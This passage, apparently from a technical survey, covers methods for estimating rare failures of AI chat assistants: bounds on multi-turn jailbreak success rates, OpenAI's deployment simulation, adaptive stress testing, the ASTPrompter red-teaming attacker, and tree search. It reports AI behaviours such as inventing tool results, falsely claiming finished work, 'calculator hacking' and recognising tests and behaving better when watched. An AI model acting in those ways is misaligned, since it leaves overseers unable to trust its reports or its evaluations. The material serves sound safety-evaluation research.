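| Mistral Large | 55% to 82% | 65% to 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% to 11% | 20% to 47% |
| Nova Premier | 1.3% to 17% | 0.1% to 11% |

The main result is DeepSeek-R1's lower bound of more than 70%, which means that for a typical cybercrime goal, at least that share of the conversations *drawn in this way* contained an answer that GPT-4o judged harmful. The bound is useful for comparing models because it covers every sequence the process can generate, not just a fixed list of attacks. On cybercrime, Mistral Large's lower bound exceeded the success rate of fixed five-question sequences by more than five percentage points in 38 of 160 combinations.

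We can infer very little about ordinary use from the 70%, because every question in the graph is there for its connection to a harmful goal, and most people never have a conversation like that. Converting it into an overall rate would again require assuming how many conversations are of this kind. The upper limits don't bound the risk from a determined attacker either, because someone who chose the questions skilfully could succeed more often than a random process does.

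Fifty conversations are also far too few to show that a model is safe. If none of the 50 contains a harmful answer, the interval's upper limit is still 7.1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 37,000 conversations with no harmful answers for every combination of goal and version.

### Replaying real conversations at scale

OpenAI's deployment simulation is the largest published use of plain sampling to estimate rare failures in AI conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed recent ChatGPT conversations up to a randomly chosen user message and had the new model reply. A grader model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. Eleven involved disallowed content or sensitive conversations, and the other nine mostly involved deception or other misaligned actions. After the release, the same grader checked real replies, so the forecasts could be tested against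 them.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded business customers, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for those uses.

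Williams and colleagues filed their GPT-5.4 forecasts and planned tests before the release. They later made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts, which are the main ones. They filed these after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The team had three hypotheses.

The data did not support the claim that the simulation beats assuming that nothing changes. The simulation was more accurate than GPT-5.2's old rates for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but no better on average ($p = 0.66$). It did better where the rates had changed, and was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

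*The simulation gave more accurate forecasts than OpenAI's existing tests for 6 of 9 behaviours* ($p = 0.047$). Those tests use prompts that provoked bad behaviour in the past. The team doesn't treat this result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected an error in the competing forecasts after seeing the outcomes. Before the correction, the simulation was more accurate for 8 of 9.

An audit of real GPT-5.4 traffic found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, which is consistent with the hypothesis that no such behaviour occurs in more than about 0.003% of replies. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004% for 700,000 samples, about seven times lower. The team's bound is higher because they made more cautious assumptions. They assumed that the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once.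 Even the 0.003% bound depends on the audit never missing a behaviour that appears ten times, and there is little evidence for that.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts. In the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12, compared with 7 for the existing tests. Individual forecasts varied a lot in accuracy, as these four behaviours show.

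| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it has not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts it has indicated are false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first two are the most similar to the refund failure, and the forecasts for both were very good. The simulation even showed the tripling in false claims about tools.

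The forecast was furthest off for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times the forecast of 1.7. Sampling error can't explain a miss of that size. If the forecast used about 200,000 replies, it was based on three or four cases, and the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval would be about 5 per 100,000. The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between the simulation and the real product.

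To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with its real replies. Any difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that behaved differently. They then compared this run with GPT-5.4's replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations, which isolated the effect of using old conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference in how they generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

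This is encouraging for developers, who can repair an environment more easily than they can predict how people will use a new model. But the comparison covers similar models released a few months apart. People might have quite different conversations with a model that has major new abilities.

Tools are harder to simulate when the model acts as an agent, because it may change files or call live services. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools for 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model that tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After the imitator got access to the original session, the code, past tool results and read-only services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. The original session also helps the imitator reproduce temporary tool failures,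 and a shop could not observe mode A without them.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can make less accurate estimates from public ones. Estimates based on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data.

### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users, in which case even a perfectly executed sample of test conversations won't measure how it behaves in real use. Williams and colleagues used three methods to check whether GPT-5.2 recognised tests. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify conversations as real use or tests, searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, and searched that reasoning for *metagaming*, which is any reasoning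 about how someone might be overseeing or grading the model.

| Sign of awareness | Real use | Deployment simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The simulation looks much more like real use than the conventional tests do, probably because most of each conversation is real. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions, seem to make the conventional tests recognizable as tests. For the refund example, this favors starting from real customer messages where possible. A language model playing the customer may be easier to spot, and the deployment simulation results don't cover that case.

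### Failures too rare for a million conversations

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, the practical limit of its experiments. Williams and colleagues add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%. If it doesn't appear, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in a million, which is 30 times the true rate. A service with a million conversations a day would have that failure about once every ten days.

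A failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many conversations, so more computing power helps only in proportion. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the bias this introduces. They caution that this would still not be enough if a new model's abilities create failures that old conversations don't bring out.

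## Searching for the most likely failing conversation: adaptive stress testing

When a failure is too rare to appear in a random sample, testers can search for it. In many searches they count any failure, however far-fetched, such as one that requires a customer to paste in ten pages of legal threats. *Adaptive stress testing* also scores how probable each disturbance is, so it favours plausible failures. Lee and colleagues set out the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

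### The objective and the reward

The method treats testing as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each step an agent sees the current state, picks an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. Here the agent is the search program, the state $s_t$ is the state of the whole simulation at step $t$, and the action is the disturbance $x_t$. The search looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

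$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}} \ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_T \in E,$$

where $E$ is the set of failure states and $T$ is the step at which the run ends. Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so Lee and colleagues turn this objective into a reward with three parts:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.} \end{cases}$$

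$R_E$ is a fixed bonus and $d$ is the miss distance. Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most probable one. The bonus does not depend on how severe the failure is, so once the search has found a failure, it spends its remaining effort on finding more probable ones.

For the refund assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the disturbance is the customer's next message, whose probability comes from the user model. The judge's output determines whether the bonus applies, and the miss distance could be one minus a severity score between 0 and 1. The refund tool's result is also a disturbance. If the tool fails in 1% of calls, a simulated tool error adds $\log 0.01 = -4.6$ to the reward.

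The assistant's randomness is harder to account for, because the same messages may lead to a false confirmation only once in a thousand tries. If the reward counts only the customer's messages, the search can repeat an ordinary conversation until a false confirmation occurs, then report that conversation as a very likely failure. Testers can switch off the randomness, but then they aren't testing the system customers use. They can instead treat each reply as a further disturbance and add its log-probability to the reward, which requires access to the assistant's token probabilities.

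The search also has to work with a judge that reads only finished conversations. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) had a similar problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, because their software took a complete flight plan as its input. Their search assembled a whole plan, ran the software once at the end, and passed the result back to the earlier steps. That approach should carry over to conversations, but their reward would not, and they caution that it may not suit other problems. It multiplies the score of a failing run by 100, and since the log-probability of a text is never positive, failures would score a hundred times worse.

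### Near collisions in the air

ACAS X warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS, when Lee and colleagues tested the prototypes. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

They drew 100 starting situations from a statistical model of US air traffic based on radar data. From each one, a tree search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps. The search controlled the pilots' manoeuvres, except that pilots always obeyed a first warning after five seconds and later ones after three. It found a near collision from 18 of the 100 starting situations. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per starting situation, it found one from 25 of 100. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft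 encounters, plain sampling found none when given the same computing time as the search.

The 18% is the search's success rate, which is about a thousand times the failure probability. A later prototype had a near-collision probability of 1.7 in 10,000 across about six million simulated encounters. We can't conclude much from the other 82 starts either, because Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

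The failures were useful to the developers. In one case with three aircraft, all the pilots received the same instruction, because the system coordinates aircraft in pairs and each aircraft had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers knew of this problem and were working on it. In other cases, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another. Lee and colleagues think such manoeuvres are rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get earlier traffic alerts that the simulator left out. The search can only rank failures by the probabilities it is given, and in a conversation those come from the simulated customer.

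### Comparing two versions

Developers often want to know what a new version gets wrong that the old one got right. *Differential* adaptive stress testing searches for exactly these cases. Lee and colleagues ran two simulations side by side, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and gave both the same random seeds. Let $G_i$ be $R_E$ if system $i$ fails and $-d_i$ if it doesn't. The total reward is then

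$$G_1 - G_2 + \sum_t \left( \log p_t^{(1)} + \log p_t^{(2)} \right).$$

It is highest for a probable situation in which the first system fails and the second stays well clear of failure.

The search covered 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best runs from each. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 had a near collision under ACAS X but not under TCAS, and they came from 10 starting situations. A search with the two systems' roles reversed found 39 such runs from 22 starting situations. This agrees with earlier studies that used plain sampling and found ACAS X safer. But the ratio of 39 to 28 doesn't measure relative risk, because the runs came from a targeted search, not random sampling, and several share a starting situation.

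A shop could use the same method to look for conversations in which only the new version of its assistant invents a refund. The comparison is imperfect, because once the two versions give different replies, the simulated customers also respond differently, even with a shared seed.

### When the other party is to blame

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) tested a simulated car in three versions of the crosswalk example, with one or two pedestrians. The reward was 0 for a collision. For a run without one, it was −10,000, minus another 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian at the end.

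The search found collisions in all three scenarios, but in two of them the pedestrian was at fault. Only the remaining scenario revealed a defect in the car, which ignored people until they had stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues had counted every collision as a failure, but they recommend counting only those the car is responsible for. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) applied formal rules of responsibility to the same kind of crosswalk test.

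The refund assistant has the same problem. If a customer pastes in a forged message from the shop's payment provider, the assistant may confirm a refund that never happened. The shop should decide in advance whether this counts as a failure, because otherwise the search may return little else.

The crosswalk study also shows how a substitute for probability can mislead. At each step, the search lost $\log(1+M)$ points, where $M$ measures how far the disturbance was from the expected one, in standard deviations. One disturbance of 10 standard deviations loses 2.4 points, while ten disturbances of 1 standard deviation lose 6.9 in total, so the single large disturbance scores better. But under the normal distribution that Koren and colleagues assumed for pedestrians, log-probability falls by $M^2/2$. The large disturbance lowers it by 50 and the ten small ones lower it by 5 in total, so the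 small ones are far more likely.

For discrete choices, testers may not have even a rough substitute. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2021) controlled eight cars that each chose between manoeuvres such as braking and changing lanes. They replaced the probability term with a danger score learned from human labels. In one of two starting configurations, the median share of unsafe moments in the failing runs rose from 21% to 32%. However, without the probability term, the search no longer favoured likely driving.

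Text is also made of discrete choices that depend on one another, but here testers have a source of probabilities, because a language model assigns one to any text. They have to choose which model to use.

### ASTPrompter and its measure of likelihood

Hardy, Liu and colleagues, who developed *ASTPrompter*, trained one language model to write text that leads another to produce unsafe content. Their reward is

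$$R = \alpha\,U(\text{reply}) + \zeta\,U(\text{message and reply}) + \gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{target}}(\text{message} \mid \text{context})}{\text{length of message}},$$

where $U$ is an unsafety score between 0 and 1 from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, and $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ are weights. During training, the attacking model wrote two alternative messages at each point, the target model continued both, and the training favoured the message with the higher reward.

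The main target was Llama-3.1 8B without the training that turns a model into a chat assistant, so it continued text instead of answering questions. Each test began with harmless text from Reddit, which the attacker and the target took turns extending for three rounds. The results include *log-perplexity*, the average number of nats per token. A nat is a unit of log-probability, and each additional nat makes a text about 2.7 times less likely.

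| Source of the attacking text | Replies scored as unsafe | Mean log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Prompts written by people | 3.0% | 4.28 |
| Untuned model | 2.6% | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter clearly succeeded much more often than the alternatives, but the evidence that its prompts were more likely is weaker. The abstract reports a success rate 5.1 times higher with inputs 2.1 times more likely, but the table suggests that these figures come from comparisons with different baselines. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter, while the fine-tuned model, which had the next-highest success rate, produced prompts slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's.

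These factors also apply to each token, so they multiply over a message. The log-probability of ASTPrompter's text averaged 0.6 nats per token lower than that of the untuned model's text. Over a 25-token message, the difference is 15 nats, which makes the message about 3 million times less likely.

There are two bigger differences from the aircraft study. The first is that the probability comes from the target model, so a message counts as likely if the target would have written it. By this measure, human-written prompts were among the least likely in the test. A search with this reward therefore tends to avoid human-sounding messages, which is the opposite of what the refund testers need. This reward makes more sense for Hardy and colleagues, who wanted to find examples for making a model safer before it becomes an assistant.

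For a test of customer conversations, the probability should come from a model of users. Naous and colleagues trained such models on 343,951 conversations with ChatGPT, starting from open models whose token probabilities anyone can read. These probabilities would still be wrong wherever the simulated users differ from real ones.

The other difference is the division by length, which lets the search make an odd request look more likely by surrounding it with predictable filler. Suppose one message has 10 tokens at 3 nats each and another has 50 tokens at 2 nats each. Their totals are 30 and 100 nats, so the short message is $e^{70}$ times more likely, but the long message gets the better score after division by length.

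### A language model at the wheel

Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, applied adaptive stress testing to language models that drive a simulated car. The paper was first titled *Adaptive Stress Testing Black-Box LLM Planners*. The models read a description of the traffic and chose a manoeuvre. The search froze the simulation at one moment and changed the prompt. It could add an instruction to drive cautiously or aggressively, remove any of four sensor readings, remove the worked examples, add noise, or shuffle the details. These changes combine into 240 different settings.

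Chakraborty and colleagues sampled five responses for each setting. They rewarded changes that led to worse driving or made the responses more varied, which they took as a sign of uncertainty. The reward has no probability term, so it treats the loss of every sensor as equally likely and doesn't account for how often a car would encounter the confusing descriptions the search looks for. The researchers note that testers could add a penalty for unlikely sensor failures.

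They conclude that searching about a quarter of the settings works nearly as well as searching all of them. But one of their own measures casts doubt on how much the search contributed. When the goal was variety in the responses, 46% of the settings in the full search produced more than two different manoeuvres, compared with 45% and 47% in the two smaller searches. A random quarter of the settings would probably give a similar percentage. With only 240 settings, testers could also try them all, which would take 1,200 responses per traffic situation.

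### How large the failure bonus must be

Suppose a simulated customer sends 8 messages of 25 tokens each, at an average of 1.5 nats per token. The log-probability of the customer's side of the conversation is then

$$-8 \times 25 \times 1.5 = -300.$$

Real users can write much more. In the data from *Controllable User Simulation*, people averaged 4.31 turns of 113 words each, or nearly 500 words per conversation. At the same rate per token, that would come to roughly 1,000 nats.

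A bonus of 1 for finding a failure is tiny on this scale. Imagine a harmless conversation in which the customer mostly says "OK, thanks", with a log-probability of $-100$. If the bonus is 1 and the miss distance is at most 1, the failing conversation scores $-299$ and the harmless one scores at least $-101$. The search will choose the harmless conversation every time. To prevent this, the testers need

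$$R_E + d > \log p(\text{failing})^{-1} - \log p(\text{harmless})^{-1},$$

where $d$ is the miss distance of the harmless conversation. In this example, the left side has to exceed 200.

Vehicle testers handle this with a large constant penalty for runs that don't fail. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, by Koren and colleagues, uses a penalty of 100,000 for the crosswalk. The penalty is needed because the bonus for failing is usually zero, according to Moss and colleagues, and a severity score between 0 and 1 adds almost nothing. ASTPrompter divides the likelihood term by length, which keeps it to a few nats but changes which failure scores highest.

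Some search methods average the rewards of related runs, so a huge penalty on one harmless run can outweigh any difference in likelihood between the failing ones. It may be simpler to rank every failure above every non-failure, and then rank the failures by likelihood.

### Why the most likely failure says so little about the total

A log-probability of $-300$ corresponds to a probability of about $10^{-130}$. The refund failures in the example have a total probability of $10^{-4}$, so it would take about $10^{126}$ different failing conversations, each as unlikely as this one, to add up to that total. Including the probabilities of the assistant's replies would make the number even larger.

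Finding one such conversation gives a lower limit on the failure probability, but that limit is only $10^{-130}$. If it is the most likely failing conversation, testers can also calculate an upper limit by multiplying its probability by the number of possible conversations. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ ways to write the customer's 200 tokens, so this limit is far above 1. The search therefore shows only that the failure probability is between $10^{-130}$ and 1. The upper limit also assumes that the search found the most likely failure, and Koren and colleagues acknowledge that it can get stuck on a less likely one.

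The most likely failure may not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. But that sequence has a probability of less than 1 in $10^{22}$, and nearly all real sequences contain around 40 tails. Similarly, the most likely failing conversation probably consists of short stock phrases and may never occur with a real customer.

The most likely failing conversation can also belong to a less common failure mode. Suppose mode A (the assistant hides a tool error) usually happens at turn 2, and mode B (the assistant gives in to pressure) at turn 6. The run stops at the first failure, so a typical mode A conversation has a negative log-probability of about 80 nats, with 75 from the customer's messages and about 5 from the tool error. A typical mode B conversation has 225. The search will strongly favour mode A, although mode B is four times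 as common. This is partly because the probability of a two-turn conversation includes every way it could have continued, while a six-turn conversation is much more specific. If the developers then fix only the conversation that the search found, the total failure probability may hardly change.

### Grouping conversations by meaning

One remedy is to search over kinds of conversation instead of exact wordings. The probability of each kind is the sum of the probabilities of all the conversations in it, so different wordings of a refund request all add to the probability of the same kind.

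Suppose testers describe each customer message as one of ten moves, such as "asks for a refund", "repeats the demand" or "threatens to leave". Eight messages allow $10^8$ sequences of moves, with an average probability of $10^{-8}$. Common sequences are far more likely than that. Testers can compare these probabilities with a failure probability of $10^{-4}$.

Testers could calculate the probabilities of the user's moves if the user model chose each move first and then wrote a message that carries it out. The probability of a sequence would then be the product of the probabilities of its moves. If the user model wrote messages directly, testers would have to sample many messages, classify them and estimate how common each move is. Any classification errors would affect the estimate.

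Grouping also means that failure is no longer a yes-or-no matter. Some conversations in a group fail and others don't, and Angell and colleagues' results suggest that the wording can make a large difference. Testers therefore have to estimate a failure rate within each group $g$, and the search should look for the group with the highest value of

$$P(g) \times P(\text{failure} \mid g).$$

Suppose 1% of customers demand a refund at least three times, and all mode B failures happen in their conversations. The assistant gives in to 0.8% of these customers, since $0.01 \times 0.008$ is 8 in 100,000, the overall rate of mode B failures. Testers who simulate only this group will see a failure about once in 125 conversations, compared with once in 12,500 if they sample from all customers. But measuring the failure rate in one group still takes hundreds of conversations, and a search may have to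 consider thousands of groups.

The result also depends on how the testers group conversations. Treating every exact wording as its own group brings back probabilities like $10^{-130}$, while putting all conversations in one group amounts to plain sampling. Between these extremes, splitting a group in two can stop it from being the most likely failure, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

The closest example among tests of language models is probably the 240 settings of Chakraborty and colleagues, who wrote a separate prompt generator by hand for each environment. They describe this as time-consuming and say that choosing a suitable set of changes is difficult. A set of customer moves would need similar work, and it would leave out any behaviour the testers didn't think of.

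## Using Monte Carlo tree search on a conversation

Monte Carlo tree search is a method for deciding which sequences of choices to try when there are too many to try them all. It became widely known through programs that play Go, and Lee and colleagues used a version of it to look for near collisions between aircraft. In a conversation, the root of the tree is the empty transcript, each branch from the root is a possible first turn, and each path down the tree is the beginning of a conversation. The search runs one conversation at a time and uses the results so far to decide which branch to follow next.

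### One pass through the algorithm

Each pass produces one complete conversation, in five steps:

1. *Selection.* The search starts at the root and follows existing branches. At a node $s$, it takes the branch $x$ with the highest value of
$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$
Here $Q(s,x)$ is the average reward of the conversations that took this branch, $N(s,x)$ is how many did, and $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node. The second term is large for branches that the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets how much this matters.
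2. *Progressive widening.* Before selecting, the search checks whether the node has fewer than $kN(s)^{\alpha}$ branches. If so, it draws a new turn at random and follows that one.
3. *Expansion.* When the search reaches a turn that is new to the tree, it adds a node there.
4. *Rollout.* It finishes the conversation with random turns, which it doesn't add to the tree.
5. *Backup.* It adds up the rewards and updates $Q$ and $N$ for every branch on the path.

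Part of the best conversation will probably occur in a rollout, so Lee and colleagues keep a separate record of the best one so far. The reward can be the stress-testing reward, or 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The constant $c$ has to suit the scale of the reward. Lee and colleagues set it to 100 for rewards that included distances between aircraft, but a value of about 1 is reasonable for rewards of 0 and 1.

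Progressive widening is necessary because a customer's next message could be almost anything. Without a limit, the search would draw a new message on every visit and never learn more about the old ones. This happens with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$, which turns the search into plain sampling. Some problems don't need widening. *Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for irrelevant text that makes a model get a multiple-choice question wrong. It created one branch for each wrong answer, so the number of branches was fixed, and used a simpler search that always expands the most promising node.

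### Why the branches are random seeds

The FAA supplied the collision-avoidance software as a compiled program whose internal state Lee and colleagues could not read or set. They could, however, control the simulator's random number generator. A *seed* is the number that starts such a generator, and the same seed always gives the same results. They therefore used seeds as the actions of the search. To return to a node, the search restarts the simulation and replays the seeds that led there.

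In the refund test, one seed per turn could determine the customer's message, the assistant's reply and the result of any tool call. The search picks new seeds uniformly at random, so each new turn is a draw from the reference distribution. The messages stay plausible because the simulated customer could have written any of them without the search.

But seeds 41 and 42 produce messages no more alike than those from any other two seeds, so the search can't improve a promising message by changing a few words. It can only sample more turns from the same point in the conversation and spend more time on those that lead to high rewards.

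### What replay requires of a language model

Replay works only if the same request always gets the same reply, and providers of hosted models don't guarantee this. OpenAI's *reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort", and Microsoft's *reproducible output* adds that longer outputs are generally less deterministic.

A seed fixes the random choice between tokens, but the probabilities can change slightly from one request to the next. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to varying server load. As LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains, servers process requests in batches, and batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. Most of these errors make no difference, but one that changes a single token can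 change the rest of the conversation. The search would then record the result under the wrong branch.

Testers who run an open model on their own hardware can avoid this. According to *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang can both run calculations that don't depend on the batch.

Saving the conversation is usually easier than replaying it. Most of a chatbot's state between turns is the transcript, which testers can store and send again. Tools complicate this. If the assistant issued a refund in one branch, testers must restore the shop's database before the search tries another. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) saves the history, the assistant, the simulated customer, the tools and the random seed before each customer message.

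They used these snapshots to test customer-service assistants on airline, retail and telecom tasks. A language model picked a customer message to replace, and the conversation branched from there with a different message. They compared 12 complete conversations per task with 8 complete conversations and 4 branches. With branches, failed conversations per 100,000 tokens from the assistant rose from 13.6 to 16.2, and tasks with at least one failure rose from 78 to 81. When the simulated customer continued from the saved point without instructions to try something different, only 75 tasks had a failure. Reusing openings saves tokens but makes the conversations more alike.

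### How deep the tree gets

Suppose the testers spend all 10,000 conversations on a tree search with $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. The root gets $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ first turns. If the visits spread evenly, the tree looks like this:

| Turn | New branches at each node | Visits to each branch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | about 3 | about 3 |
| 4 | about 2 | 1 or 2 |

After three or four turns, the branches have too few visits to compare, and the rest of the conversation comes from random rollouts. A bigger budget helps very little. The number of visits per branch is the square root of the number at the turn before, so to add one turn, testers would have to square the budget, from 10,000 conversations to 100 million.

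This is a problem for the refund test. Mode A (the assistant hides a tool error) typically happens at turn 2, which is well within the tree. Mode B (the assistant gives in to pressure) typically happens at turn 6. The search can learn which openings tend to lead to Mode B, but not much about the messages just before it.

Lee and colleagues used $k = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.85$ and 2,000 passes. If visits were spread evenly, these settings would give about 320 branches at the first step, and the tree would thin out after three or four steps, in simulations of up to 50 steps.

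Real searches concentrate their visits on some branches, so the tree grows deeper there and shallower elsewhere. If the search sends 60% of the visits at every node down a single branch, that path still has about 168 visits at turn 8. The other 99 openings share 4,000 visits, or about 40 each.

The search concentrates its visits more when the openings differ more in reward. With rewards of 0 and 1 and $c = 1$, an opening that leads to failure half the time would get about two thirds of the visits. An opening that leads to failure 0.8% of the time would get about 105 visits if the others got 100 each. For failures as rare as those in the refund example, the search is therefore hardly better than plain sampling unless it has a good severity score, such as one that rises when the assistant starts to make concessions. A much smaller $c$ would concentrate the visits more, but partly on openings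 where a failure happened by chance.

### ProbeLLM: a tree search over test questions

*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Monte Carlo tree search to find language-model errors. Each node is a single test question with a known answer. A language model writes new questions from existing ones, using web search and Python to construct them and check the answers. At the top of the tree, the search chooses between *macro*, which looks for new topics, and *micro*, which varies a question within its topic. Below that, it uses the upper-confidence formula, where $Q$ is the share of a node's follow-up questions that the target model got wrong.

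The researchers tested 12 models, starting from questions in five existing benchmarks and running 100 simulations per benchmark. The models got between 31% and 90% of the generated questions wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rates were 71% to 90%, compared with 38% to 67% with AutoDetect and 35% to 46% with PAIR, two earlier automated methods.

The search also found more varied errors than the existing benchmarks did. When the researchers grouped Llama-3.1-8B's errors by topic and type of mistake, they got 19 groups from ProbeLLM and 4 from the benchmarks. However, 32% to 51% of the errors, depending on the model, didn't fit into any group. Human reviewers judged about 94% of the reference answers correct, so some of the apparent errors were probably faults in the questions.

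ProbeLLM shows that tree search can find many errors for less than 10 cents per question. But it doesn't test multi-turn conversations or estimate how often a model makes errors in use. Each step deeper in its tree rewrites a question again instead of continuing a dialogue. *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness* (2026) runs tree search over multi-turn dialogues with a simulated user, but uses it to choose which model should answer next.

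### Why the share of failures in the tree is not a probability

Imagine that customers open the conversation in one of 100 equally likely ways. After one of these openings the assistant fails half the time, and after the others it never fails. The true failure probability is

$$\frac{1}{100} \times 0.5 = 0.5\%.$$

With $c$ slightly above 1, the search sends about 60% of its visits to the dangerous opening, so about 30% of the conversations in the tree fail, which is 60 times the true rate. A different $c$ would give a different percentage for the same assistant.

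ProbeLLM's results show a similar effect. The researchers repeated some tests with two other models writing the questions, and got these average error rates over four benchmarks:

| Target model | Questions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Questions by Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32% | 46% |
| Ministral 8B | 55% | 61% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest error rate in one column and ties for the second highest in the other. It's unclear how much of the difference comes from faulty questions, but neither column gives a general error rate for these models.

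Testers can correct for uneven visits by reweighting the branches. They calculate the failure rate for each opening, multiply it by the probability of that opening, and add up the results. In the example, this gives the true rate, $0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.5\%$. With seed actions, the openings in the tree are random draws from the reference distribution, so they all get the same weight, however often the search visited them. The same applies to the branches at each later turn.

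Reweighting can't correct for openings that the search never drew. If 1% of customers use the dangerous opening, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 first turns in the tree contains it. None of the 10,000 conversations would then show this failure. For failures that depend on the opening, the testers have only 100 independent observations, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%.

### Averages that come out too low

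Reweighting also assumes that the estimated failure rate within each branch is right on average, which usually isn't true in an adaptive search. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that the average observed score for each option tends to be too low when a procedure favours options that have scored well so far. Their proof covers common upper-confidence rules.

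They give an example with three draws, which works for conversations too. Take two openings that each lead to failure half the time. The testers run each once, then run a third conversation with whichever opening failed, or with the first opening if there is a tie. The first opening has four equally likely histories:

- *Both fail.* The first opening gets the extra conversation, and its average is 75% in expectation.
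- *Only the first fails.* It gets the extra conversation, and its average is again 75%.
- *Neither fails.* It gets the extra conversation, and its average is 25%.
- *Only the second fails.* The first opening gets no more conversations and stays at 0%.

The mean of these is 43.75%, although the true rate is 50%. The second opening's average is also 43.75%. The search runs more conversations from an opening with too many early failures, which brings its average back towards the true rate, but it may never run enough from an opening with too few to correct the average.

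The bias can be much larger for rare failures. Suppose an opening leads to failure 1% of the time. The search tries it 20 times, abandons it if nothing fails, and otherwise tries it 1,000 more times. The first 20 tries have an 82% chance of producing no failures, which leaves the estimate at zero. The average estimate is about 0.2%, a fifth of the true rate. An upper-confidence search never abandons a branch permanently, so its bias should be milder, but it may run out of budget before it returns to the branch.

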